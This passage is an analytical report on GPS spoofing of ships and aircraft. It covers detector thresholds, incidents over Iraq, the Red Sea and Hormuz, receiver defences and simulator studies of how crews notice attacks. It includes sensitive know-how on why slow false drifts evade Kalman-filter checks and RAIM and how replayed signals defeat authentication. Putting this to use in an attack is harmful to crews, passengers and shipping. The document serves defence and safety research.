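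The captain's corrections were good seamanship. Ships routinely meet currents, and an officer estimates a current by comparing the position predicted from the compass and speed log with the GPS position. When the GPS position is false, the same calculation makes the attack look like a current.

According to the paper, some of the other cross-checks are unlikely to help much. Comparing radar echoes with the charted coast does help considerably, but the echoes often fit the chart badly even in normal conditions, because tides move the shoreline and charts lack detail. Many crews therefore don't use the overlay or wouldn't trust it to reveal an error in their own position, so INTERTANKO's high ranking of the method needs qualification.

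### Comparing each fix with the predicted one

Bhatti and Humphreys also built a detector that automates the officer's comparison. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for combining a prediction with new measurements, predicts where the ship should be at the next check from its last position, heading, speed and estimated current. The gap between the GPS fix and that prediction is called the innovation, ν. The detector calculates

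q = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

where S describes how large the gap normally is. In a single direction, q is just the gap divided by its usual size, squared. If q exceeds a threshold λ, the detector raises an alarm.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the crew will put up with. With honest signals, q follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the chance of exceeding λ is e^(−λ/2). For a check every T seconds and one false alarm per M seconds on average, that gives

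λ = 2 ln(M / T)

The paper allows one false alarm a month. With a check every 250 seconds, the interval used for the yacht, the threshold λ is about 18.5, and the gap has to reach 4.3 times its usual size to trigger an alarm.

If an attacker moves the false position sideways at 0.5 knots, the ship goes 0.5 nautical miles, or 926 metres, off its track in an hour. In the paper's example settings, currents ordinarily vary by about 0.4 knots, so the attack looks much like a current that the model has not yet learned. A rough calculation from those settings gives a usual gap of about 38 metres after 250 seconds, when the alarm threshold is about 160 metres. After an hour, the usual gap is about 230 metres and the threshold is about 830 metres. The table shows what the detector would find at its first check if the attack began just after the previous check.

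| False sideways drift | Check every 250 seconds (alarm at about 160 m) | Check every hour (alarm at about 830 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 knots | 64 m: no alarm | 926 m: alarm more likely than not |
| 0.5 m/s, the yacht's first stage | 125 m: usually no alarm | 1,800 m: alarm |
| 2 m/s, the yacht's second stage | 500 m: alarm | 7,200 m: alarm |

Frequent checks miss the slow drift, and later checks miss it too, because after the first one the filter adds part of the false movement to its estimate of the current, and the gap shrinks to about 40 metres. Hourly checks are more likely to catch the slow drift, but by then the ship is half a mile off course, and a faster attack could have moved it several miles.

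Bhatti and Humphreys chose the interval that works best against the worst attack in a plausible range. For a ship that can safely stray 3 kilometres, the interval is about 100 minutes, and the worst attack still has a 67% chance of taking the ship past that limit undetected. The chance exceeds 90% when the limit is 400 metres or less. It falls almost to zero only when the limit is 7 kilometres or more, so the method protects ships best in the open sea, where they need it least.

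The team later ran the detector on data recorded during the test, using five timings for the checks. None of the five detected the slow stage before the yacht was 200 metres off its track, but four detected the fast stage before it was 700 metres off. The trial was imperfect because the yacht's speed log was out of order and the researchers had to assume a constant 15 knots. They doubt that any detector limited to a ship's usual instruments could reliably catch a subtle attack in time.

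### Flights over Iraq, September 2023

The flights over Iraq were very different. OPSGROUP's *FAA warning issued, further serious navigation failures reported* (2023) includes a report from the crew of an Embraer Legacy 650, a business jet flying from Europe to Dubai. In Baghdad airspace, the aircraft and both of the crew's iPads lost GPS, and the inertial reference system stopped working properly.

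According to the crew's own account, which RNT Foundation reproduces more fully, they realised there was a problem only when the autopilot began turning left and right. GPS error messages followed a couple of minutes later. The equipment showed the aircraft about 80 nautical miles off track, and the crew asked controllers for headings to steer. They reported that they had nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance.

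The first effective warning came from the aircraft's behaviour. It would have been hard to miss, but it came after the automation had begun to act on false data.

Aviation Week's *The Serious Threat Of GPS Spoofing* describes another business jet, a Challenger 604, flying to Qatar on 9 September. Its crew met minor jamming near Turkey and lost both GPS sensors close to the Iraqi border. They knew they had lost GPS and continued on the inertial system, with no way of knowing that this backup would fail too. It failed north of Baghdad, showing them 70 to 90 miles off track with a ground speed of zero and a wind of 250 knots.

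The distances in both accounts come from equipment that the false signals had corrupted, so they show how badly the navigation had failed, not how far the aircraft strayed.

Some crews also noticed a fault without understanding it. According to The Washington Times (2023), the crew of a Boeing 777 asked a controller, "What time is it, and where are we?" OPSGROUP's first warning, *Flights misled over position, navigation failure follows*, urged operators to give crews information about fake signals and a plan for dealing with them, which suggests that many crews had neither.

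In some cases, air traffic controllers noticed the error. ICAO's *GPS Spoofing in Iraq*, a paper for a regional meeting, records that controllers occasionally saw an aircraft leave its intended route. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Update* (2023) describes a crew who learned of the problem from a controller, and mentions other aircraft with subtle tracking errors that went undetected. Some of these errors would have lasted longer without the controllers' radar.

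Interference is well established here because many crews on different aircraft types described the same failures on the same airway within a few weeks, which an ordinary technical fault could not plausibly explain. The details of each flight depend on what the crews remembered and chose to report.

### The grounding of MSC Antonia, May 2025

The 304-metre container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals off Jeddah on 10 May 2025, while sailing from Sudan. There is good evidence of interference in the area. The day before, UKMTO, a British naval office that relays warnings to merchant ships, said several vessels had reported disruption lasting hours in the Red Sea. The positions in the ship's own AIS broadcasts also jumped about, and one was some 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025).

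Whether interference caused the grounding is much less certain. The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea* (2025) treated the idea as speculation three days after the accident. Two days later, Schuler's (2025) headline, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, presented it as settled. The confirmation came from an executive at Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company, who had reviewed AIS data. He called the event jamming but described false signals that gave the crew a wrong position, which is spoofing.

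Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* gives weight to the agreement of several analyses, while noting that the shipping company had not publicly confirmed spoofing. These analyses are less independent than they appear, because Windward, Pole Star and Lloyd's List Intelligence all used the same ship's broadcasts. Those broadcasts can show only that the ship's reported position was false.

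They cannot show what the officers saw or believed, and the published accounts include nothing from the bridge. A position 80 kilometres inland should have been obviously false to anyone looking at the chart. If interference did contribute, the crew may have been misled by a smaller error that they didn't notice among the jumps, or they may have known that GPS was useless and failed to fix their position another way. Until someone publishes the crew's testimony or the ship's voyage data, the case is not evidence for either explanation.

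### The Front Eagle and Adalynn collision, June 2025

Two oil tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided near the Strait of Hormuz shortly after midnight on 17 June 2025, during fighting between Israel and Iran. There had certainly been GPS interference here too. gCaptain's *Phantom Tankers GPS Interference Roils Gulf Shipping* cites tracking data that placed the Front Eagle on land in Iran on 15 June. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* reports that interference affected about 1,000 vessels in the region between 12 and 15 June and links it to a higher risk of collision.

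But the false position on land came more than 24 hours before the accident. Lloyd's List's *Tankers collide in Strait of Hormuz* quotes its ship-tracking manager, Richard Smale, a former deck officer, who thought navigational error was the more likely cause. In his reconstruction, the Front Eagle was heading south at about 12 knots and catching up with the Adalynn, which was moving at about five. The Adalynn turned to port, perhaps without the Front Eagle's bridge crew noticing. The Front Eagle then turned to starboard, apparently to avoid a collision, which put it in the Adalynn's path.

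Smale's account fits how ships avoid each other. Officers judge another vessel's bearing and distance by radar and by eye, and a false GPS position does not change those measurements. It can corrupt the AIS information that officers use as a secondary aid, and a bridge team busy with malfunctioning equipment has less attention for traffic. Either problem could have played a part, but nothing published shows that one did.

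The UAE's energy ministry reached a similar view from preliminary information. Elimam and El Dahan report in *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says* that the ministry blamed a misjudgement by one of the vessels and did not link the collision to interference. The Front Eagle's owner also called it a navigational incident, though an owner has an interest in how people see an accident. This evidence gives little support to the suspicion that interference caused the collision.

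*GPS Interference Testing* (Department of the Interior, 2026) reports that military jamming was active when an aircraft crashed in New Mexico and may have contributed to the crash. Here too, the presence of interference does not establish that it was the cause.

### What equipment can detect for the crew

If people are poor at noticing slow drifts, much depends on whether the equipment can notice for them. RAIM, the self-check in ordinary receivers, passes a coherent set of false signals, and the equations show why. Suppose a spoofer wants the receiver to compute the false position p*, with a clock error b*. For each satellite i, at position sᵢ, it sends a signal whose delay corresponds to the distance

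ρᵢ = |p* − sᵢ| + c·b*

The receiver solves the equations and gets the false position, p*. With four satellites, the solution always fits exactly. With ten, the six spare equations fit as well, because the spoofer calculated all ten from p*. Checking whether the equations agree may detect the spoofing while the receiver is using a mixture of true and false signals, since no single position then fits them all.

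A receiver can also use the direction of the signals to detect spoofing. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while a single transmitter sends all its counterfeits from one direction. A receiver with two antennas can detect this by comparing the signal at each. Bhatti and Humphreys considered this method especially promising for ships, where the extra size and cost of the equipment matter less than on a small drone. The yacht's captain co-wrote the study they cite for it.

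Comparing GPS with an inertial system works well for detecting sudden jumps in position. An inertial system uses no radio signals, so if GPS reports a jump of 200 kilometres and the accelerometers have measured no such movement, GPS is wrong. Slow drifts are harder to detect because even a good airliner inertial system can drift by about a nautical mile in an hour, and an alarm has to allow for that much disagreement to avoid sounding on normal flights. A false drift of half a knot stays within that limit for a long time. In hybrid units, the false signal may also pull the inertial estimate along with it.

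Some methods test the inertial data over a longer period. Bhatti and Humphreys credit Khanafseh and colleagues (2014) with an early method of this kind for aircraft, but point out that its analysis assumed the test period began when the attack did, a moment a real defender does not know.

Authentication tests where the data came from. Galileo satellites send the navigation message on their civil signal with a short code computed from a secret key, and reveal the key a little later. The receiver then uses the key to recompute the code and check that it matches. A forger cannot produce a matching code for false data before the key is public, but the scheme does not fully protect the timing. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, which makes the receiver calculate a false distance from an authentic message.

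An alert would still have to reach the crew in a form they can use. EASA finds that no current cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing. A German project called JASPER (Jamming/Spoofing Event Recognition System) aims to provide such an alert, with support from the European Space Agency. *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reports that the partners presented the results of the first phase in October, and that the avionics maker f.u.n.k.e. AVIONICS was then adapting a receiver that DLR, the German aerospace centre, had already tried in flight.

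JASPER is meant first for the Airbus A320. It would be a device added alongside the existing receivers, and it would show its warnings on the electronic flight bag, the tablet or similar display that pilots use for charts and documents. This design avoids rebuilding the aircraft's avionics, which is slow and expensive, but it also means that JASPER would not stop false data from reaching the navigation computer or the terrain warning system. The crew would learn sooner that the signals were suspect and would still have to deal with the consequences.

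### Attacks that leave no report

Reports of real incidents probably overstate how often crews notice spoofing, because a crew that never notices has nothing to report. Suppose that 100 crews meet false positions. In 90 cases the position jumps and every crew notices. In the other 10 it drifts, and only one crew notices. The database then holds at most 91 reports, all from crews who noticed. It omits the nine crews who were fooled, and in those cases nothing else had revealed the error.

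An accident can reveal such a case, as it did with the Royal Majesty. If the wind had been a little weaker, the ship might have passed clear of the shoal, and the officers might have blamed the current for a late sighting of land. Tracking data would not necessarily reveal these cases either, because algorithms that flag impossible speeds tend to miss the same slow drifts that crews miss.

Hidden attacks may still be rare. To push a ship gradually off course, an attacker has to start the false position at the ship's true one, know its intended track and keep following the ship. The military transmitters behind most of the present interference make the reported position jump, and their operators have no reason to steer a particular airliner or tanker. When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote their paper, nobody had confirmed a subtle malicious attack.

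Slow errors can also arise unintentionally, as in the Trinity House jamming trials. No one knows how often this happens in real operations, and more incident reports from crews would not settle the question, because measuring how many people miss a false position requires someone who knows when it began. Experimenters know this when they time pilots and ships' officers in a simulator.

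## What do simulator experiments show about noticing and diagnosing an attack?

Most of the controlled evidence comes from four simulator experiments, two on pilots and two on ships' crews, with about 150 participants in total. They suggest that crews usually notice within minutes when an instrument suddenly goes wrong, but rarely think of an attack unless someone has raised the possibility.

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and diagnosis means correctly identifying the cause. In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) use Grazioli's 2004 model of how people detect deception on the internet to explain how someone can detect a problem without diagnosing it. In this model, a person first notices a cue that contradicts their expectations. They then think of possible explanations, test each one, and combine those that pass into an overall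 judgement. A person who quickly notices an odd reading will still not diagnose an attack if they never consider one as a possible explanation.

### How long crews take to notice

In *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions* (PNT is positioning, navigation and timing), Castro, Conceição and Campaniço Cavaleiro measured detection times in the Portuguese Navy's navigation simulator. Six navigation teams from vessels ranging from small patrol boats to corvettes, 42 people in all, brought a simulated ship into Lisbon. The satellite signals were normal on the first leg, spoofed on the second and jammed on the rest. Three teams noticed the spoofing immediately, two more noticed within three minutes, and the sixth took nine minutes.

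The researchers treated three minutes as the limit for a resilient team, because the teams reported the ship's position about that often. A team that stays within the limit passes on at most one false report. At 10 knots a ship covers about 930 metres in three minutes and 2.8 kilometres in nine, which is a large difference in a harbour entrance.

Castro (2022), in the dissertation of the same title, adds that the slow team reported the false position throughout the leg. The legs averaged about 1.7 nautical miles, which takes about nine minutes at 11 knots. So the team may have noticed the error only when the leg ended and jamming cut off the position completely.

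Teams that noticed the problem did not always keep their ship on its route. The average distance from the planned route rose by 60 to 80% during the disruptions, though it remained small. Three of the six teams kept to the route at least as well as they had with good signals.

Conditions in Lisbon favoured detection. The false position jumped 600 metres in a single step. Each team had about seven people and, in confined waters, normally takes bearings on landmarks and reports the result every few minutes. A 600-metre error soon conflicts with those bearings. A merchant ship in open water may have only one or two people on the bridge and no landmarks in sight.

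Less experienced crews did worse even with the same advantages. Before the main study, Castro's group ran trials with three teams of midshipmen, who navigated into the port of Setúbal. One team never detected the spoofing and kept using the electronic chart in its reports. Afterwards, that team's chart operator rated their own awareness of the situation higher than the other two teams' operators rated theirs. This is only one case, but it shows why crews' ratings of their own awareness are a poor way to find out what they missed.

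Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, timed 30 student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. Each student flew a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft, through three scenarios:

- On a flight from Naples to Fort Myers, false courses, distances and times led the pilot towards the wrong one of two nearby airports.
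- On an approach to Tampa in bad weather, a false heading led towards the left-hand runway instead of the right-hand one, and the displayed airspeed was too high.
- After take-off from Daytona Beach, the displayed airspeed fell to zero.

The students took 46.7 seconds on average to react to an anomaly, but this does not show how long they took to recognise spoofing. The researchers do not report how many students the false data misled. Students who looked longest at the main flight data tended to respond more slowly, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.189) and accounts for less than 4% of the variation in response times. The researchers also tracked eye movements by eye, using a stopwatch.

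It is hard to say whether a real encounter would take more or less time. The simulator software could not falsify the moving map, so a student on the flight to Fort Myers who compared it with the flight display could see the aircraft's true position and path. Real spoofing can corrupt the map as well. In other ways the simulation was harder than a real flight, because the researchers left out alarms, backup navigation and air traffic controllers, any of which might have alerted the pilot.

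### Why the first guess is a broken instrument

Durieux and colleagues found that all 30 students appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Students at every level of experience tended to look for information that confirmed their first idea. The researchers conclude that pilots lack awareness of spoofing.

Their scenarios only partly support this conclusion. An aircraft measures its airspeed from the pressure of the air entering a tube, while GPS gives speed over the ground. A blocked tube can make the airspeed reading fall to zero, but spoofing should not. A faulty airspeed instrument was therefore a sensible diagnosis of what the students saw in the Tampa and Daytona Beach scenarios, but the researchers' definition of a failed response included believing that the airspeed indicator had failed. The flight to Fort Myers is a fairer test of whether pilots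 think of spoofing, though the accurate map makes it unusual.

Gontar and colleagues provide better evidence, although they falsified a ground radio beacon instead of GPS. They recruited 22 pilots, all of whom had at least passed the theory exam for an airline licence, and excluded one who did not meet the requirements. The pilots believed the experiment was about cockpit design. They flew an approach to Munich with the autopilot off to keep them busy. The approach required a left turn 3.8 nautical miles before a beacon.

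For half the pilots, the needle pointing to the beacon swung round when the aircraft was still 8 miles away. A needle normally does this when an aircraft passes over a beacon, so the false reading looked like an ordinary event at the wrong time. The correct response was to carry on and turn at 3.8 miles. Without a warning, only four of ten pilots did so. The others turned too early, and most of them thought they had already overshot the beacon.

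According to Gontar and colleagues, the pilots did not consider an attack when they tried to work out what was happening. They had a ready explanation that called for immediate action. The yacht's captain in the 2013 test faced the same difficulty, since a slowly drifting position looks like the effect of a current. But the four pilots who turned in the right place show that a pilot can respond correctly without a diagnosis by doubting the needle and giving more weight to other information.

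Working out a strange reading also takes attention away from flying. In the 25 seconds after the needle swung, pilots without a warning spent 35% of their viewing time on the basic instruments for speed, altitude and attitude, compared with 60% for pilots on an undisturbed approach. The unwarned pilots also reported a higher workload, averaging 49 on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, compared with 24 for an undisturbed approach.

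The success rate of four in ten is weak evidence of how pilots in general would do, because the researchers designed the problem so that about half would fail, giving them enough people in each group to compare. Their main result is that pilots under attack decided correctly less often than the others, in 11 of 20 flights compared with 19 of 22, counting flights with and without a warning together. The reported p-value of 0.04 somewhat overstates the evidence for this difference, because the calculation treats two flights by the same pilot as if different pilots had made them.

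### Does a warning help?

Gontar and colleagues also tested what happens when pilots are warned of an attack. In one of each pilot's two experimental flights, an air traffic controller said 11 miles before the beacon that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack" that might have compromised its systems. The controller then prohibited further radio contact, so the pilot could not ask for details. The pilots in the other group, whose aircraft were not attacked, got the same warning as a false alarm. The table shows how many pilots turned in the right place.

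| | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| No attack | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The warning seems to have helped pilots who were under attack but led to worse decisions among those who were not. Three pilots with working instruments made the wrong turn after a false warning, while none with working instruments did so without a warning. Overall, pilots decided correctly in 15 of 21 flights with a warning and 15 of 21 without one, so the gain and the loss cancelled out.

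These figures allow a rough calculation of how reliable a warning has to be. Write π for the probability that an attack is really under way when the warning comes. A true warning raised the share of correct decisions by 3/10, and a false one lowered it by 3/11. The warning does more good than harm if

(3/10) π > (3/11)(1 − π), which gives π > 10/21 ≈ 0.48

A warning as vague as this one would therefore have to be right about half the time. The calculation only illustrates the trade-off, because the groups were too small to establish either effect. If the warning made no difference to pilots under attack, a gap as large as seven against four would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

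The effect on workload is clearer. A true warning reduced the average workload score from 49 to 42, and a false one raised it from 24 to 37. Pilots who had been warned of a real attack had an explanation for the swinging needle, but after a false warning they had to check everything to find that nothing was wrong. Afterwards, pilots said they would have liked to know which parts of the aircraft the attack affected and what the consequences might be. A warning that named the beacon might have helped more and done less harm when false, but the experiment did not test one.

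A briefing before the voyage can also introduce the idea of an attack. Kurt, Farag and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* with 61 certificated seafarers, who took a simulated ship through the Istanbul Strait and experienced spoofing at a set time. A control group received a routine briefing, while a test group received one about cyber threats to the ship.

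The test group did better on every kind of measurement the researchers report. EEG recordings of brain activity indicated that the group was more vigilant and less stressed. Eye-tracking showed that they relied less on the main electronic display and checked it more against independent sources. They also scored higher on a combined index of performance (p < 0.001), and a larger share completed the passage safely.

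These results are the best evidence that a cheap measure, a briefing about cyber-attacks, can change what crews do. The eye-tracking and performance data matter most because they do not depend on self-reports. The test group also reported noticing more unusual equipment behaviour and feeling more suspicious, but people who have just been briefed may report suspicion because they know the experimenter expects it.

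Everyone in the experiment met a real spoofing event, so it could not show whether briefed crews would also distrust good equipment. Gontar's three misled pilots show that this can happen. The experiment also did not test how long any effect of the briefing lasts, because the crews sailed the strait in a single run with the briefing fresh in their minds. An officer on a three-month contract may hear a similar briefing once and meet spoofing weeks later.

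The Lisbon experiment exposed naval crews to spoofing on a simulated bridge four years before the Istanbul experiment by Kurt and colleagues. Palbar Misas also lists 20-minute full-bridge exercises with simulated cyber-attacks, including a drift in GNSS position in a traffic separation scheme, where ships keep to one-way lanes. Kurt and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first empirical evidence from seafarers exposed to cyber-attacks in a simulator. Their experiment may still be the first to compare briefed and unbriefed merchant seafarers under spoofing, since the Lisbon study had no such control group.

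### Does experience help?

In Florida, the average response time fell as experience rose:

| Experience | Students | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners without a licence | 7 | 52.3 seconds |
| Private licence, some with an instrument rating | 14 | 46.9 seconds |
| Commercial licence or instructor rating | 9 | 42.0 seconds |

The trend is plausible, but the published test does not support it. Durieux and colleagues report an F statistic of 221.90 against a critical value of 7.71. An F test of this kind checks whether groups differ by more than the spread within them would predict, and for 30 people in three groups the critical value is about 3.35. Comparing the labels of the three levels (1, 2 and 3) with the three average times reproduces both published numbers. That comparison shows only that the times, which average 47, are larger numbers than the labels, which average 2. It does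 not account for how much the students within each level varied, which is needed to tell whether a difference of 10 seconds is more than chance variation.

The other findings on experience are mixed. The more experienced students had fewer failed or dangerous outcomes (p = 0.005) and were more likely to use the radio when unsure. They also seemed less inclined to fixate on the GPS display or overestimate its reliability, but a single analyst made these yes-or-no judgements for each student, and the researchers treat them as exploratory. More experienced students were no less likely to seek confirmation of their first guess.

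In the Munich experiment, experience gave pilots no obvious protection. The researchers assigned pilots to groups at random without matching them for experience, and those who faced the attack had flown about 6,060 hours on average, compared with 950 in the other group. That group still made more mistakes, so a lack of flying hours cannot explain the result. However, one pilot with 23,000 hours raises the group's average considerably, and some of the others had only a few hundred.

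A likely explanation is that general experience helps pilots handle an aircraft in an odd situation but doesn't help them recognise an attack. As Gontar and colleagues point out, people become expert at recognising something only if they meet it often enough and its signs are reliable. The pilots in their study had never trained for a cyber-attack, and the student pilots in Florida probably had little or no contact with spoofing. Airline crews who now cross the eastern Mediterranean or the Gulf every week have had far more practice and may recognise a jump in position much faster than any of these participants, but none of the four experiments set out to test such crews.

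In Lisbon, the two teams that kept closest to their route had completed a full training programme only two months earlier, while the average time since training for all six teams was more than two and a half years. Both teams also kept using the electronic chart by entering fixes from landmarks, whereas other chart operators often gave up on it. Training is a reasonable explanation, but the researchers picked out the two best teams and then looked for what they had in common. Even on a measure unrelated to performance, two given teams out of six would take the top two or bottom two places two times in 15. The study examined well over a dozen measures, so a couple of such matches should turn up by chance.

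### Trust on paper and trust in practice

There is only poor evidence that people's stated trust in a system predicts how they will use it, so a questionnaire may not identify the crews most at risk. In the trials at Setúbal, the midshipmen who reported the least trust in the equipment kept closest to the route on average, and those who reported the most never noticed the spoofing. Castro and colleagues did not find this pattern again in the main study, where the chart operators of the two best teams reported no less trust than the others. But all six operators rated their trust at around 4 to 4.5 out of 5. With so few people and such similar scores, the study could hardly have detected a connection even if one existed.

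Knowing which equipment used satellite navigation did not reliably change the teams' behaviour either. In a questionnaire after the run, the navigation officers and chart operators in every team correctly identified AIS as using it. Yet teams had kept relying on AIS information on the chart and radar during the disruptions. The researchers suggest that people concentrating on the ship's position may not recall what they know about AIS, or that habit overrides it.

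Because the questionnaire came after the exercise, some participants may instead have worked out the connection during the exercise, too late to act on it, and then answered correctly. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to ask the same questions before the exercise, which risks revealing the purpose of the experiment.

In the Florida experiment, the most experienced students reported somewhat more confidence in GPS before flying, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. But during the flights, the analyst more often judged the less experienced students to be overconfident in it. Experienced pilots may still check GPS even if they think it is excellent.

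Trust ratings fall after an attack. In Munich, pilots rated their trust in the aircraft's systems at 5.5 out of 7 after an undisturbed flight and at 4.0 after an attack without a warning. Smith and colleagues also saw trust fall in a separate experiment with attacks on cockpit systems. But a lower rating after the flight does not show that the pilot doubted the right instrument at the right moment, which is what calibrated trust depends on. Where people look and what they do are more direct measures of that.

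### How well do these participants represent real crews?

The table compares the four experiments.

| Study | Participants | False input | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gontar and colleagues | 22 pilots, 21 of them analysed | Beacon needle swings 8 miles early | Correct turns under attack: 4 of 10 without a warning, 7 of 10 with one | Small, unmatched groups and a problem designed to defeat half |
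| Castro and colleagues | 42 people in six navy teams | Position jumps 600 metres | Five teams noticed within three minutes and one after nine | Too few teams to explain the differences |
| Durieux and colleagues | 30 student pilots | False course, distance and airspeed | Average response of 46.7 seconds, with instrument failure as the first guess | Accurate map, and airspeed does not come from GPS |
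| Kurt and colleagues | 61 certificated seafarers | Spoofing at a set time in a narrow strait | More cross-checking and more safe passages after a cyber briefing | No run without an attack, so no measure of false suspicion |

People in an experiment expect something to happen, which affects how they interpret a strange reading. Bayes' rule shows how much expectation can matter:

odds of an attack after the cue = odds before the cue × strength of the cue

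The strength of the cue is how many times more likely it is during an attack than without one. Suppose a mismatch between two instruments is 100 times more likely during an attack. A participant who starts out thinking there is a one-in-ten chance of an attack should be about 92% sure after seeing the mismatch. An officer on an ordinary voyage who starts at one in 10,000 should, reasoning just as correctly from the same evidence, still think an attack only about 1% likely. A briefing or warning works partly by raising the starting estimate, which also makes a false suspicion more likely when nothing is wrong.

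The experiments differ in how much they alerted participants to a possible attack. Gontar and colleagues concealed their purpose best, but the pilots in the attack group saw the same swinging needle twice and may have been more wary the second time. The Florida students answered questions about their trust in GPS and its risks before they flew, and then faced three attacks in a row. In Lisbon, the information leaflet mentioned resilience and adversity but not satellite navigation. Even so, the teams knew that researchers were recording them, and navy evaluators assessed two of the six sessions. Crews on a routine passage have much less reason to be alert.

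Mistakes in a simulator also don't put anyone in danger. Some of the Florida students flew in ways that would have been seriously hazardous in a real aircraft, and the researchers think the lack of danger may explain why the students reported a fairly low workload. A crew in real danger might check more carefully, or might have less attention to spare.

Real equipment can also produce more alarms than a simulator. The Florida experiment had no alarms, but in live trials at sea, according to Shaw, the loss of GPS set off alarms on several bridge systems in quick succession and temporarily overwhelmed the mariners. Such a burst of alarms can speed up detection but make diagnosis harder.

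The greatest difference may be time. The Florida scenarios lasted between 5 and 15 minutes, and the most striking cues in Munich, Lisbon and Florida were abrupt. The Royal Majesty's officers had a day and a half to notice an error that grew by about half a mile an hour, and each new position differed little from what they expected. The false course to Fort Myers comes closest to a gradual error, but the accurate map revealed it. The detection times of three minutes in Lisbon and 47 seconds in Florida are therefore a poor guide to how long a crew would take to notice a slow drift.

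## What happens to trust in warnings when most of them are false?

A terrain warning is much harder to miss than a slowly drifting position. A loud recorded voice says "Pull up!", and pilots train to respond within seconds. But in airspace with spoofing, many of these warnings are now false. Some crews have obeyed them and climbed without clearance towards other traffic. Others have ignored them or switched the system off, which leaves them less protected from real terrain.

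### Why warnings sound over the sea and fail near mountains

After spoofing, the look-ahead part of the terrain warning system searches its database for high ground around the false position. Suppose an airliner is cruising at 37,000 feet over the Mediterranean when a false signal places it at Beirut airport, close to sea level. The database contains mountains of about 10,000 feet a short way inland, so the system may calculate that the aircraft is about to hit them. OPSGROUP blames falsified altitude data for the false warnings crews get in cruise.

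The same kind of error can also prevent a real warning. If the false position is over the sea while the aircraft is descending towards mountains, the look-ahead part finds no high ground and gives no warning. The basic radio-altimeter layer still works, but CANSO points out that it detects only the terrain directly below the aircraft. Its warning may come too late where the ground rises steeply.

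OPSGROUP considers every spoofed flight likely to lose the terrain system's look-ahead function. It also found that pilots commonly but wrongly believe that deselecting GPS in the route computer protects the terrain system. Pilots who believe this are more likely to mistake a false warning for a real one, and to assume the way ahead is clear when the system gives no warning.

### What crews did when the warning sounded

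In April 2024, the crew of an aircraft cleared to land at an airport near a conflict zone got a terrain warning in clear weather. According to CANSO, the crew reported that they were going around (abandoning the landing) and climbed without clearance to 6,500 feet, at about 4,700 feet per minute. The published go-around procedure stopped at 2,000 feet, and the aircraft also overshot the 6,000 feet the crew had selected. CANSO gives the starting altitude of the climb as 1,800 feet in its summary and 3,000 feet in its case study, but the two accounts otherwise largely agree. No other aircraft was above, and the flight landed safely.

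Two months later, the crew of an airliner at 37,000 feet in the same region responded to a terrain warning by climbing towards an oncoming aircraft at 38,000 feet. Controllers warned them about the traffic. The airliner climbed 400 feet before descending again, so the two aircraft briefly lost the standard separation of 1,000 feet. The collision avoidance system might not have helped, since terrain warnings take priority over its alerts.

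A steep climb from cruising height is also dangerous because the engines have little power to spare in thin air. OPSGROUP received reports of speed falling rapidly into the red band on the display, which means the aircraft was close to a stall. Passengers and cabin crew may not be wearing seat belts. EASA cited pilots' reactions to false pull-up warnings when it revised its safety bulletin in July 2024.

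Other crews judged the warning false and continued. AeroInside's *Supernova B738 near Tel Aviv on Jul 27th 2025, double GPS failure* (2025) describes a Boeing 737 freighter descending through 8,500 feet over the Mediterranean, about 60 nautical miles from Tel Aviv, when both GPS units failed. The system then issued a pull-up warning. The captain continued because the aircraft was over water and the crew could see clearly. The aircraft landed safely.

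The Los Angeles Times' *Israel’s ‘GPS spoofing’ tricks missiles, but also commercial airplanes, dating apps* (2024) describes Fadi Ramadan, an Airbus A320 pilot who had practised the escape climb every six months for 15 years and called it "muscle memory". He was about to apply full power when he saw the runway ahead and realised that the mountains were not nearby.

Both pilots could look out of the window, so neither decision depended on anything the spoofer could falsify. The crew of an Airbus A319 approaching Bacău in Romania on 2 December 2025 had a harder case. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a notice from the French accident investigators, gives preliminary Romanian data. GPS fault messages appeared several times during the descent. The navigation system indicated high accuracy, but the aircraft ended up about 4 nautical miles to the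 right of the radio beam that marks the runway centreline. The crew got a terrain warning while trying to rejoin the beam. They climbed to about 11,000 feet, asked controllers for headings and landed.

The notice lists the event as involving "proximity to ground", so this warning may have been genuine. A crew that had learned to dismiss terrain warnings after GPS trouble could easily have dismissed it.

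In July 2024, a Boeing 787 abandoned two landings, one of them only 50 feet above the ground. Tangel and FitzGerald, in *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*, attribute the trouble to a series of instrument problems that followed the loss of GPS. They mention no terrain warning, so the case is weaker evidence about warnings. It does show how several failures at once can disrupt a landing, when a crew has least time to judge an alarm.

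### Have crews stopped believing the warnings?

OPSGROUP reports that false terrain warnings are now so common that crews treat warnings with suspicion and react late. It calls this "normalisation of deviance", a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined for the way NASA came to accept damaged rocket seals before the Challenger accident. OPSGROUP fears that the suspicion will extend to the basic layer of terrain warnings, which satellite spoofing does not affect. Crews also described "spoofing fatigue", and one said, "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting".

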